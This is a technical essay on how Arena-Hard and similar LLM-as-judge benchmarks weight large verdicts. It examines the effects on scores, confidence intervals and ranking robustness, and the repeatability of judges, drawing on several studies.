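If we measure both losses from a tie, a large loss lowers an evenly matched candidate's Arena-Hard score three times as much as a small one, as the weights suggest. For other candidates, the ratio can be anything from 1 to 5.

Start with a candidate that has weighted wins N and total weight D, and turn one of its ties into a small loss. The candidate gives up half a win, and the total weight stays the same because both verdicts count once. The score falls by

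0.5 / D

Now turn the tie into a large loss instead. The candidate again gives up half a win, but the total weight rises by 2, because a verdict that counted once now counts three times. The new score is (N - 0.5) / (D + 2). When D is large, this is lower than N/D by about

(0.5 + 2W) / D

Dividing this by the penalty for a small loss gives 1 + 4W. The same steps for wins show that a large win raises the score about 5 - 4W times as much as a small one.

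| Weighted win rate W | Large loss compared with small loss | Large win compared with small win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Linear scoring, any score | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Suppose a candidate has 300 large wins, 340 small wins, 160 ties, 175 small losses and 25 large losses. Its weighted wins are 900 + 340 + 80 = 1,320 and its total weight is 1,650, so W is exactly 0.8 and its score is 80.0. Changing ten of the ties to small losses would lower the score to 79.7, and changing them to large losses would lower it to 78.7. Changing them to large wins would raise it only to 80.5.

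The weights are symmetric. If every win became a loss of the same size and every loss a win, a score of W would become 1 - W. The asymmetry comes from averaging, because a loss moves the average towards 0 and a win moves it towards 1. A candidate at 0.8 is four times as far from 0 as from 1, so an extra copy of a loss moves its score four times as far as an extra copy of a win. If one of this candidate's small losses became large, four of its small wins would have to become large to make up for it.

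The effect is reversed at the bottom of a leaderboard. For a candidate with a W of 0.05, a large loss lowers the score only 1.2 times as much as a small loss, but a large win raises it 4.8 times as much as a small win. "Penalised more for large losses" is therefore a good description of the rule for strong models, but for weak models the rule is mainly a bonus for large wins.

Arena-Hard counts a large verdict three times by default, but users can change this number. If a large verdict counts k times, a large loss lowers a candidate's score 1 + 2(k - 1)W times as much as a small one. With k = 2, a large loss lowers an evenly matched candidate's score twice as much as a small one, the same as under linear scoring. The default k = 3 therefore penalizes large losses more heavily than linear scoring does for any candidate with a W above 0.25. Whether strong models should be penalized more for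 large losses, and which k would be statistically best, are separate questions.

### Adjusting for length and style

Two of the benchmarks correct for judges' preference for long answers, but they treat large verdicts differently. WildBench turns a small win into a tie when the winning answer is much longer. The rule works in both directions, so a candidate that narrowly loses to a much longer baseline answer also gets a tie. Leaderboard users can choose the length limit or turn the rule off.

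Suppose 20 of P's 60 small wins came from answers that exceeded the limit. P's linear score would fall from 45 to 40, because each of those wins would be worth 0.5 instead of 0.75. If those 20 had been large wins, the rule would not have changed their value.

The method of Li and colleagues leaves the verdicts as they are and changes the model that interprets them. They add a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

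log odds of a win = difference in strength + effect of the difference in style

Style here means the length of the answer and how densely it uses headings, bold type and lists. For each feature, the program divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) give 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 20 / 60, or 0.33. The fit then estimates how much each feature sways the judge, and the model strengths left after removing that effect describe how the models would compare if their styles were the same.

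Li and colleagues tested style control by telling models to change their style. When they asked Llama 3.1 70B to explain everything in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, below the ordinary version's 41.7. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 2.5 points from the same instruction without style control and lost 4.3 with it. Style control may go too far, since some of the added detail could have been useful to the reader.

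With style control, the score no longer equals W. All candidates share the same estimates of how style sways the judge, so verdicts on one model affect the scores of others, which is a reason to fit all the models together. According to Yorke, the documentation for version 2.0 of the benchmark lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official configuration. The 1 + 4W result describes the unadjusted score and is only a guide to the official one.

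### Three copies are not three observations

Counting a large loss three times increases its effect on the score without adding evidence. If the judge misread the candidate's answer, that mistake is also counted three times. A score that uses unequal weights is therefore usually less certain than one that weights the same number of verdicts equally.

The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted verdicts. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If half of 1,000 verdicts are large, the weights add up to 500 × 3 + 500 × 1 = 2,000 and their squares to 500 × 9 + 500 × 1 = 5,000, so the effective sample size is 2,000² / 5,000 = 800. The verdicts carry about as much information as 800 equally weighted ones, although the program handles them as 2,000 wins and losses.

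If large verdicts have a weight of three and small ones a weight of one, the effective size of 1,000 verdicts is at least 750. It reaches that minimum when a quarter of the verdicts are large. The weighting therefore loses at most a quarter of the information, assuming large verdicts are no more reliable than small ones. If large verdicts identify the better model more reliably, the extra weight can recover some or all of that loss.

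The more serious problem is how Arena-Hard estimates its margins of error. It uses the bootstrap, which imitates repeating an experiment by drawing new samples from the data already collected. From a list of 1,000 items, the program draws 1,000 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some items appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates the score from that sample. LMSYS repeated this 100 times and took the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the scores.

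A bootstrap's result depends on which items it resamples. The program for the original version of Arena-Hard writes three identical rows for every large verdict, then resamples the rows rather than the verdicts. It therefore treats 2,000 rows as 2,000 independent results. A new sample can include one copy of a large loss without the other two, which could not happen if someone repeated the evaluation.

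This makes the intervals too narrow. For an evenly matched candidate with no ties and half its verdicts large, drawing from 2,000 rows gives a margin of about 2.2 points on either side, while an effective sample of 800 gives about 3.5. Li and colleagues' interval for Claude 3 Sonnet, which scores 46.8, extends 2.3 points below and 2.7 above. This is closer to 2.2 than to 3.5, but the comparison is rough because the share of large verdicts affects the margin.

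The intervals are also too narrow because the program draws the two verdicts on each prompt separately, as if they were independent. If the two verdicts always agreed, 1,000 verdicts would amount to 500 independent ones, the effective size in the example would drop to 400, and the margin would be 4.9 points. Since judges often change their verdict after a swap, the true margin probably lies between 3.5 and 4.9 points. Yorke avoids both problems by drawing whole prompts with all their verdicts.

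The benchmark's reported separability depends on narrow intervals. Li and colleagues count a pair of models as separated when their intervals do not overlap, and report that Arena-Hard separates 87.4 per cent of pairs among twenty models. Wider intervals would overlap more often and lower that figure, but measuring the drop would require a recalculation from the original verdicts.

For strong candidates, much of the uncertainty comes from a few verdicts. Each verdict adds to the variance (the square of the standard error) in proportion to its squared weight times its squared distance from W. At a W of 0.8, a large loss contributes 9 × 0.64 = 5.76, a small loss 0.64 and a large win 0.36. In the record with 300 large wins and 25 large losses, the large losses make up 2.5 per cent of the verdicts but produce 37 per cent of the variance.

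### How few votes can change the leader

A bootstrap shows how much a ranking varies when verdicts drop out at random. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the worst case, which is the fewest votes someone would have to remove from a leaderboard to put a different model at the top.

Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that support the leader most, and fits the Bradley-Terry model again without them. The new fit is exact, so every change of leader that the method finds is real. But it selects the votes using an approximation, so it may miss a smaller set whose removal would also change the leader.

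In a set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough. The lead passed from one version of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4-0125-preview, to an earlier one, GPT-4-1106-preview. Removing three votes changed the membership of the top five. Other leaderboards required more:

| Data | Judge | Votes or matches removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
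| NBA basketball | none | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | none | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two decisive votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). GPT-5.1 assessed both exchanges and judged that neither vote matched what a typical user would prefer.

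Surprising losses have this much influence for the same reason that large losses lower a strong candidate's score more than a weak one's. In a Bradley-Terry fit, a loss lowers a model's estimated strength in proportion to the chance the model had of winning, and a win raises it in proportion to the chance it had of losing. If a model should beat an opponent 95 per cent of the time, one loss to that opponent has 19 times the effect of one win. In Chatbot Arena, this imbalance comes from weak opponents. In Arena-Hard, where every candidate faces the same baseline, it comes from the candidate's own high score and the weight of three.

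When scores are close, one or two odd judgements can decide first place. Removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to change the top-ranked model, which mostly shows that the two leading models were practically tied. Huang and colleagues deliberately picked the most damaging votes, and losing two at random would almost never have had the same effect. Measured by the share of data removed, basketball ratings were slightly more sensitive than those from Chatbot Arena with a language model as judge, so the problem is not limited to language models or careless voters.

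MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, was by far the most robust of the language model leaderboards. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and its questions may be the reason. Another possible reason is that it compares only six models. This leaves more room for large gaps between neighbouring models, and in their analysis, rankings were harder to change when the gaps were larger. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

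The study did not include Arena-Hard, but the same concern applies because its top scores were close. In Li and colleagues' table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 79.3 to 79.2. For a candidate with the 80 per cent record described above, deleting a single large loss adds 0.15 points, more than the gap between those two models. Their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so a careful reader would already treat them as tied.

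To make rankings more robust, Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters for more than a winner, for example how confident they are. They note that Chatbot Arena could add these ratings to its existing ranking model as weights, much as Arena-Hard does with large verdicts. The weights would strengthen the signal if confident votes are right more often than others. But if each confident vote counted three times, one confident mistake could change a ranking that would otherwise take three mistakes to change.

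## The reasons for penalising large losses, and the objections

The one reason LMSYS gave for penalising large losses was that it helped to separate models. A more intuitive reason is that a very bad answer can harm the user. The two reasons need different evidence.

### The argument from stakes

The intuitive argument has three premises:

1. A badly wrong answer harms a user more than a slightly weaker one does.
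2. Judges give large losses to badly wrong answers and small losses to slightly weaker ones.
3. A score should count results according to how much they matter to users.

If all three are true, a large loss should lower the score more than a small one. Few people would dispute that badly wrong answers do more harm than slightly flawed ones. For example, a command that deletes the wrong files is worse than a correct command with a clumsy explanation. The doubts are about what the label measures and whether Arena-Hard's rule fits the argument.

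Arena-Hard gives large wins the same triple weight as large losses, so excellent answers can offset terrible ones. Suppose a pharmacy compares two models with a baseline on 100 questions about medicines. The steady model ties with the baseline on every question. The erratic model recommends a dangerous dose in 20 answers, which are large losses, gives superb explanations in 25 others, which are large wins, and ties on the remaining 55.

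Arena-Hard's rule gives the steady model 50 and the erratic one 53.9, even though the erratic model would have endangered a fifth of its users. Those users gain nothing from the clear explanations given to others. If large verdicts had no extra weight, the erratic model would score 52.5, so the weighting that supposedly penalises disasters increases its lead.

The rule is therefore different from loss aversion, which means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. A loss-averse person might refuse a coin toss that pays £110 for heads and costs £100 for tails. A loss-averse scoring rule might add 1 point for a large win and subtract 2 for a large loss. The erratic model would then average -0.15 and the steady model 0, so the steady model would rank higher, as the pharmacy would want.

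Near the top of a leaderboard, Arena-Hard's rule resembles loss aversion, because averaging means a large loss lowers a model's score more than a large win raises it. The effect reverses for weak models, even though a dangerous dose is just as dangerous when a weak model recommends it.

### When a large loss is not a failure

A verdict describes the difference between two answers, so a candidate can lose badly because the baseline's answer is excellent. Suppose a user asks how to cancel a gym membership, and the candidate correctly explains the notice period. The baseline does the same, drafts the cancellation letter, and points out that a recent price rise allows the user to leave immediately. A judge could reasonably call the baseline's answer much better, and the candidate would then take a large loss for a correct and useful answer.

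Harm can also go unpenalised when both answers would cause it. If both models give the wrong notice period and the user has to pay for another year, the verdict is probably a tie.

A model's WildBench score depends heavily on the baseline. On a scale from -100 to 100, Claude 3 Haiku scores -46.9 against GPT-4-Turbo and 21.4 against Llama 2 70B, although its answers are no more harmful in the first comparison than in the second. Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo grade each answer on its own from 1 to 10. Haiku's leaderboard figure for these grades converts to an average of about 7.5, and the grading instructions describe answers at 7 or 8 as good but improvable. A model can therefore score far below a strong baseline while giving mostly good answers, though a good average doesn't rule out some harmful ones.

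Defenders of the penalty can reply that Arena-Hard's fixed baseline, GPT-4-0314, is competent but rarely outstanding. Sixteen models score higher than it in the leaderboard published by Li and colleagues. When a candidate loses badly to a baseline like that, it is most likely because the candidate got something wrong. Lin and colleagues classify over 57 per cent of the prompts as coding and debugging, where an answer often either works or doesn't, which makes this explanation more plausible. The reply would be weaker for open-ended writing or for a stronger baseline.

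Some evidence supports this reply. LMSYS found that GPT-4-Turbo heavily penalised errors that led to a wrong final answer. This shows that failures often lead to large losses, but the reply requires that most large losses come from failures. LMSYS also based this finding on cases where GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus disagreed, which may not be typical.

A better test would draw large losses at random and have people check each of the candidate's answers without seeing the baseline's. If most of those answers failed at the user's task, the label would be a reasonable measure of failure on this benchmark. Neither LMSYS nor Li and colleagues report such a check.

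### What the judges reward

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) deliberately damaged a small Llama 3 model's Arena-Hard answers. They made several versions of the full set, each with one type of change, and had a judge score the answers again. For one version, the researchers altered one important fact in each answer. For the others, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers under instructions to leave the facts alone.

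| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One wrong fact | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These results fit poorly with the argument from stakes, because a model that put an error in every answer lost about an eighth of its score, while one that was correct but rude lost nearly all of it.

However, the changes were not equally large. In the published example, a user asks about building a chatbot that answers questions from files, and the model responds with a long plan. The factual change affects only one sentence, which now recommends formatting the data inconsistently. A reader might notice the odd advice and still be able to use the plan. The sarcastic version mocks the user throughout. Testing whether judges neglect serious harm would have required errors that ruin the whole answer.

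The setup also differed from the standard benchmark. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was told to grade correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style separately before giving an overall verdict, but not to answer the prompt itself first. In a related test with four judges, the models' style grades had an average correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores, compared with 0.881 for correctness. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges prioritise style over facts.

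Their own analysis of 12,000 judgements suggests another explanation, which is that a judge that likes an answer may give it high grades for everything. Grades for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together, and all three were tied about equally closely to one underlying factor. The near-perfect correlation therefore doesn't show that style decided the verdict. The experiment with altered answers is better evidence, because it changed the style and measured the result.

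It is less clear whether the planted errors changed the winners or only the strength of the verdicts, because the weighted score combines the two. If a model had 40 small wins and 60 small losses, its score would fall by about 13 per cent if five of the wins became small losses, but also if seven or eight of the small losses became large, which would leave the winners unchanged.

Changes in strength alone can't explain the fall of 96 per cent. If every winner stayed the same, the worst possible change would be for all large wins to become small and all small losses to become large. That would divide the ratio of weighted wins to weighted losses by at most nine, so the score could fall by no more than 89 per cent. Sarcasm must therefore have made the model win less often, and a benchmark with binary judgements would be open to the same bias. For the other changes, the published figures don't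 show whether the choice of winner or the strength was affected. The study is a reason to distrust these judges' verdicts in general, but it doesn't show that their strength labels are less reliable than their choice of winner.

### The argument from separation

The argument behind LMSYS's stated reason can be set out in two premises:

1. A large difference between two answers is a surer sign than a small one that the models themselves differ.
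2. Giving surer signs more weight makes the gaps between models' scores larger relative to chance variation.

If both are true, counting large verdicts more heavily separates models better. Because a large win can be as informative as a large loss, Arena-Hard's symmetric weights fit this argument better than the argument from stakes.

The first premise is plausible but not certain. A large difference usually leaves less doubt about which answer is better, but one answer is weak evidence about a model. For example, a candidate may lose badly because its response was cut off halfway, which might not happen again.

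The published evidence for better separation consists mainly of benchmark comparisons from 2024. Li and colleagues compared the separability of Arena-Hard with that of MT-Bench and the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2.0, using twenty models, which form 190 pairs.

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of verdict | five-point comparison | binary comparison | score for each answer |
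| Prompts per model | 500 | 800 | 160 |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Pairs separated | 166 | 158 | 43 |

The large gap between Arena-Hard and MT-Bench is almost no evidence about the penalty, because MT-Bench has far fewer prompts and, in its usual form, doesn't compare answers at all. AlpacaEval is a closer match, but Arena-Hard separates only eight more pairs, and the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts, judging setup and baseline. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that Arena-Hard's developers credited its closer agreement with human votes to the choice of prompts, although the type of verdict had changed as well.

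Eight pairs is a small difference compared with those in other experiments by Li and colleagues. They applied their selection method to WildChat, another collection of user queries, and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. Separability was 86.7 per cent for the selected prompts and 75.6 per cent for the random ones, a difference of 21 pairs. On the original prompts, replacing GPT-4-Turbo with Llama 3 70B as judge lowered separability from 87.4 to 81.6 per cent, or by 11 pairs. The five labels were the same throughout, so changing either the prompts or the judge can shift separability by more than the eight-pair gap between Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

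In another experiment, Li and colleagues judged each prompt in only one order, and Arena-Hard's separability was 80.5 per cent, lower than AlpacaEval's 83.2. The smaller number of verdicts probably explains most of the drop, but the result means that five-point verdicts don't guarantee better separation than binary ones.

The penalty can also raise measured separability without adding information, because the extra copies of large verdicts make Arena-Hard's original confidence intervals too narrow.

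A benchmark with high separability can still confidently rank models in the wrong order, so Li and colleagues also measured agreement with Chatbot Arena. A pair of models scores 1 if both rankings confidently put the same model ahead, −1 if they confidently disagree, and 0 if either ranking can't separate the two. With Claude 3 Opus as judge, Arena-Hard's separability was still 83.7 per cent, but its agreement fell from 90.9 to 66.7 per cent. A heavier penalty for large losses would need to do well on both separability and agreement.

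### The missing comparison

A direct test of the penalty would keep the same prompts, answers and verdicts and change only the weight of a large verdict from three to one. This would require recalculating the scores but no new judgements. Neither LMSYS nor Li and colleagues report such a test, even in the paper's appendix. LMSYS says the penalty was effective but gives no figures that isolate its effect.

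Feuer and colleagues later varied several parts of Arena-Hard, including the baseline, the judge's instructions, the questions and the use of both answer orders, but they did not vary the weight on large losses. The baseline and the instructions made the most difference.

Gao and colleagues had twelve language models judge the same 18 systems with binary verdicts and with five-point verdicts, weighting the five-point verdicts as Arena-Hard does. They compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. On Arena-Hard's prompts and with its original baseline, GPT-4-Turbo's binary verdicts gave a rank correlation of 0.93, against 0.89 for its five-point verdicts. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the correlation was 0.72 with binary verdicts and 0.90 with five-point verdicts. Binary verdicts gave the higher correlation for most judges.

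This comparison still does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the labels and the weights changed together. The five-point rankings may have been worse because of the extra weight, or because judges found the longer list of labels harder to use. Gao and colleagues suggest the second explanation for the open models. They also measured agreement with human votes rather than separability.

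The results show that Arena-Hard's prompts help even without a penalty for large losses. When all verdicts were binary, each of the twelve judges agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena on Arena-Hard's prompts than on AlpacaEval's.

### Why WildBench does not settle the question

WildBench uses linear scoring, so a large loss lowers a model's score twice as much as a small one. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between WildBench scores and Chatbot Arena's ratings on difficult English prompts, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard. This difference alone does not show that the milder penalty is better.

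But those correlations come from only six top models. Across all 14 models with scores on every benchmark, the correlations are 0.97 and 0.93. WildBench also uses different prompts, checklists for the judge and three baselines, any of which could account for the difference. Its separate scores, which grade each answer without comparing it to another, reach a correlation of 0.95 on the top six models.

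These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of figures follow a straight line. Arena-Hard's win rates bunch together near their limits of 0 and 100, while Chatbot Arena's ratings have no such limits. This can lower Arena-Hard's correlation even when it ranks the models in the right order.

Kendall's correlation depends only on the order of the models, and it is almost the same for the two benchmarks, at 0.912 for WildBench and 0.890 for Arena-Hard. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so if there are no ties, WildBench orders four pairs differently from the human ratings and Arena-Hard orders five differently. A difference of one pair is too small to show which penalty is better.

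*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study of five language models as judges, could not distinguish systematic bias from chance using a ranking of nine systems. The judges' Kendall correlations with human votes ranged from 0.167 to 0.889, but each was within the range expected if a judge with the same overall error rate made its mistakes at random. WildBench's best-known comparison with Arena-Hard uses only six systems.

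### Why three?

Even if large losses should count for more, that doesn't mean they should count three times. Neither LMSYS nor Li and colleagues explain why they chose three, and a different weight can change which model leads.

Defenders of the penalty can answer that every scoring rule involves a choice of weights, so the weights implied by binarising and linear scoring need justifying too. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a weight of one as neutral, but it doesn't justify a weight of three.

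The argument from stakes would require an estimate of harm. A wrong dose of medicine may matter thousands of times more than an awkward sentence, while a much worse limerick hardly matters at all, so no single weight for large losses can represent both. An evaluator who cared mainly about harm would need weights that depended on the prompt and applied only to losses.

Under the argument from separation, the weight would depend on how much more reliable large verdicts are than small ones at identifying the better model. That could be estimated from data, and it would probably vary between judges, since some give large verdicts much more readily than others. If a judge's large verdicts were no more reliable than its small ones, the weight would be one. The argument from stakes could still justify a heavy penalty for the same judge, because a failure can be serious even when it is hard to identify.

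## How repeatable the strength of a preference is

A judge can change where it draws the line between a small and a large loss while still picking the same winner. Under Arena-Hard's weights, turning a small loss into a large one lowers an evenly matched candidate's score by the same amount as turning a small win into a small loss. For a candidate with a weighted win rate of 0.8, the first change lowers the score 1.6 times as much as the second. Yet most studies of judges count only changes of winner.

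The line between a slight and a strong preference can move when the same judge sees the same answers again, when the instructions change, or when the judge changes. These cases need different remedies, because averaging repeated judgements reduces random variation but doesn't correct a judge's consistent severity.

### Running the same judge again

Yorke published the most detailed test of this on Arena-Hard in October 2026. Every run used the same 500 prompts from version 2.0 and the same answers from the candidate, GPT-4.1 mini, and the baseline, o3-mini. The judge was one fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable next word. She ran the standard instructions three times and each of seven alternatives twice, for 17 runs in one day.

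For each prompt, Yorke scored the verdicts from -2 for a large loss to 2 for a large win and averaged the scores from the two answer orders. A positive average counted as a win for the candidate, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie.

With the standard instructions, the candidate scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 in the three runs. The score varied by about one point, but 21.2 per cent of prompts changed between win, tie and loss from one run to another. Most of these changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 in the candidate's favour and 49 in the baseline's. Only 2.0 per cent of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other, and the other changes were into or out of a tie.

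A one-point difference can still change a model's rank when many models have similar scores. When Yorke scored the three runs with Arena-Hard's own method alongside 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th.

The changes were concentrated on prompts where the judge had only a weak preference:

| Average of the two verdicts, in either direction | Verdicts that produce it | Outcomes that changed on a rerun |
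|---|---|---|
| 0 | two ties, or two verdicts that cancel out | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | a tie and a small win, or a large win and a small loss | 33.8% |
| 1 | two small wins, or a large win and a tie | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | a large win and a small win | 4.3% |
| 2 | two large wins | 5.5% |

The middle column lists the combinations that favour the candidate, and the same combinations with wins and losses exchanged favour the baseline.

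Yorke took the averages in the first column from one run and counted the changes between the other two, so the lower rate of change among prompts far from zero does not follow automatically from their distance from it. If the judge had chosen between "slightly" and "significantly" at random, a strong verdict in one run would have been a poor predictor of how stable the prompt was in the others. Prompts with an average of 1.5 or 2, which requires at least one strong verdict, changed about a quarter to a third as often as those with an average of 1. Strong verdicts are therefore some evidence of how firmly the judge prefers an answer, as the argument from separation requires.

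However, this result concerns only the winner. A prompt that goes from two large losses to two small ones counts as unchanged, although its effect on an Arena-Hard score falls by two thirds. Yorke's closest measure of the grade itself is a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes disagreements of several steps more than those of one step. Across all five grades, the kappa between two unchanged runs averaged 0.76.

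A firm preference can also be wrong. One prompt was a programming problem with three worked examples, so Yorke could run both programs on them. The candidate's program failed all three and the baseline's passed all three. The judge had nevertheless given the candidate a decisive win in May 2026, though a repeat run in August reversed the verdict. This single case doesn't show how often firm preferences are wrong.

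Other judges are much more consistent. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, allowing only three verdicts (A, B or tie). On Arena-Hard's original prompts, the share of verdicts that changed was 0.13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 5 and 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the prompts where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, it changed about 40 per cent of the time. Ayyagari suspects that tiny rounding differences in shared computing services cause the variation, but did not test this.

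Yorke's rate is probably higher for several reasons. She chose two nearly equal models, so many prompts were close calls. Each outcome also combined two verdicts, and a tie in one order with a small win in the other counted as a win. That rule explains little of the difference, since treating such prompts as ties lowered the rate only from 21.2 to 19.3 per cent. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict may matter most, because outcomes changed on only 2 to 7 per cent of prompts in her setups without reasoning.

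Unstable verdicts on close pairs have a limited effect on a ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a judge will sometimes change its verdict on two nearly equal competitors, and these changes average out over many comparisons. When LMSYS judged GPT-3.5-Turbo three times on the original Arena-Hard, the scores were 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75. A consistent tendency to call losses large would not average out, and a rerun would not reveal it.

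### Changing the instructions

The eight setups in Yorke's experiment combine three two-way choices. The judge used either Arena-Hard's criteria or criteria that put accuracy first. It either reasoned before giving its verdict or returned only the label. It was also either given no description of the task or told that the prompt came from a coding assistant.

| Setup | Average score | Ties | Outcomes changed on its own rerun | Outcomes different from standard setup |
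|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.5 | 18.5% | 21.2% | |
| Coding description | 53.9 | 18.2% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 21.1% | 19.3% | 26.9% |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.1 | 19.3% | 19.3% | 28.2% |
| Label only | 49.4 | 43.5% | 5.6% | 41.6% |
| Label only, coding description | 49.9 | 41.0% | 7.0% | 37.7% |
| Accuracy first, label only | 49.5 | 52.7% | 2.0% | 46.6% |
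| All three changes | 49.7 | 50.6% | 3.4% | 44.3% |

The last column overstates the effect of the instructions, because some outcomes would have changed anyway. Yorke corrected for this by subtracting the average rerun rate of the two setups. After this correction, putting accuracy first changed the outcome on 6.7 per cent of prompts, but the score barely moved. The coding description changed the outcome on 3.8 per cent, mainly mathematics prompts, for which the description was false.

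Asking for the label alone had a far larger effect. Ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 per cent, and the score fell by 4.09 points to 49.4. If the new ties had replaced wins and losses in proportion, the score would not have fallen below 50, so the change hurt the candidate more than the baseline. After the correction for chance, the label-only judge changed the verdict on 28.2 per cent more prompts. It named the opposite winner on only 4.0 per cent of prompts.

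Repeatability alone is a poor goal, because a judge that called every comparison a tie would be perfectly repeatable but useless for comparing models. In this setup, the label-only judge was far more repeatable than the standard one, partly because it called so many ties.

The label-only instructions dropped the steps in which the judge writes its own answer and corrects mistakes, as well as the explanation, so the experiment can't show that the missing explanation caused the change. A judge that no longer looks for errors has less reason to prefer either answer. The tie rates also don't show whether the threshold between small and large losses moved, because they concern the middle of the scale. A setup could produce more ties while treating clear failures as before.

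Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results (26.4 per cent) had the same outcome in all 17 runs. Yorke scored the verdicts with equal spacing, but Arena-Hard's weights led to the same conclusions for the main comparisons. The results come from one pair of models, chosen because they were close, and she expects fewer changes when one model is clearly better.

### Changing the judge

LMSYS's 2024 comparison of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as judges gave early evidence that judges have different thresholds for a strong preference. Opus was more lenient towards errors and rarely rated an answer "significantly better", while GPT-4-Turbo did so readily. The difference was clearest in coding and mathematics.

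LMSYS also reported that 80 per cent of the two judges' verdicts were at most one step apart. A small loss and a large loss are one step apart, so such pairs count towards the 80 per cent even though the penalty depends on the difference between them. A figure this high is also easy to reach, since two judges who picked at random among a small win, a tie and a small loss would be within one step 78 per cent of the time.

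Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46.8 with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 63.6 with Opus, while Yi-34B scored 23.1 and 46.6. Opus's reluctance to give large verdicts almost certainly doesn't explain all of Yi's rise, and some of the winners probably changed too. Yi's ratio of weighted wins to weighted losses rose by a factor of 2.9. If Opus had named the same winners and only softened some large verdicts, the ratio could at most have tripled, and only if GPT-4-Turbo had called every loss large and Opus had called every one small. LMSYS suspected that Opus favoured other Claude models, which would affect which answer it preferred rather than how strongly.

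Severity alone can still reverse a ranking. Suppose two judges assess a coding model on 100 verdicts and agree on every winner:

| What happened | Verdicts | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the candidate's program runs | 10 | large win | large win |
| The candidate explains its program better | 50 | small win | small win |
| The baseline explains its program better | 10 | small loss | small loss |
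| The candidate's program fails on unusual inputs | 20 | small loss | large loss |
| Only the baseline's program runs | 10 | large loss | large loss |

The candidate wins 60 per cent of the comparisons under both judges. With Arena-Hard's weights, the lenient judge gives it 80 / 140, or 57.1 per cent, and the strict judge gives it 80 / 180, or 44.4 per cent. A second candidate with 55 small wins and 45 small losses, all concerning explanations, scores 55 per cent under both. The first candidate ranks above the second under the lenient judge and below it under the strict one. This happens only because the judges disagree about how serious it is to fail on unusual inputs, which the first candidate does more often than the baseline, and not because either judge is biased against it.

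More recent judges differ from GPT-4.1 by more than chance. In runs from May 2026, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini changed the score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3 per cent of the outcomes. Claude lowered the score by 3.97 points and changed 35.0 per cent of the outcomes. The weighted kappa with GPT-4.1 was 0.44 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude, well below the 0.76 between two runs of GPT-4.1. She ran each replacement only once, with different generation settings, so the gap doesn't come from the models alone.

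Choosing a judge by how well its scores correlate with people's does not solve the problem, because a correlation does not change when a judge lowers every mark by the same amount. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), eleven language models marked essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human marks to 189 below, but their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

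A constant shift like this matters less in a comparison because it lowers both answers' scores equally. The same study also found that, on average, the models scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. This pattern would matter more, because a judge that compresses the range of scores in this way could pick the right winner but rate a large difference as small.

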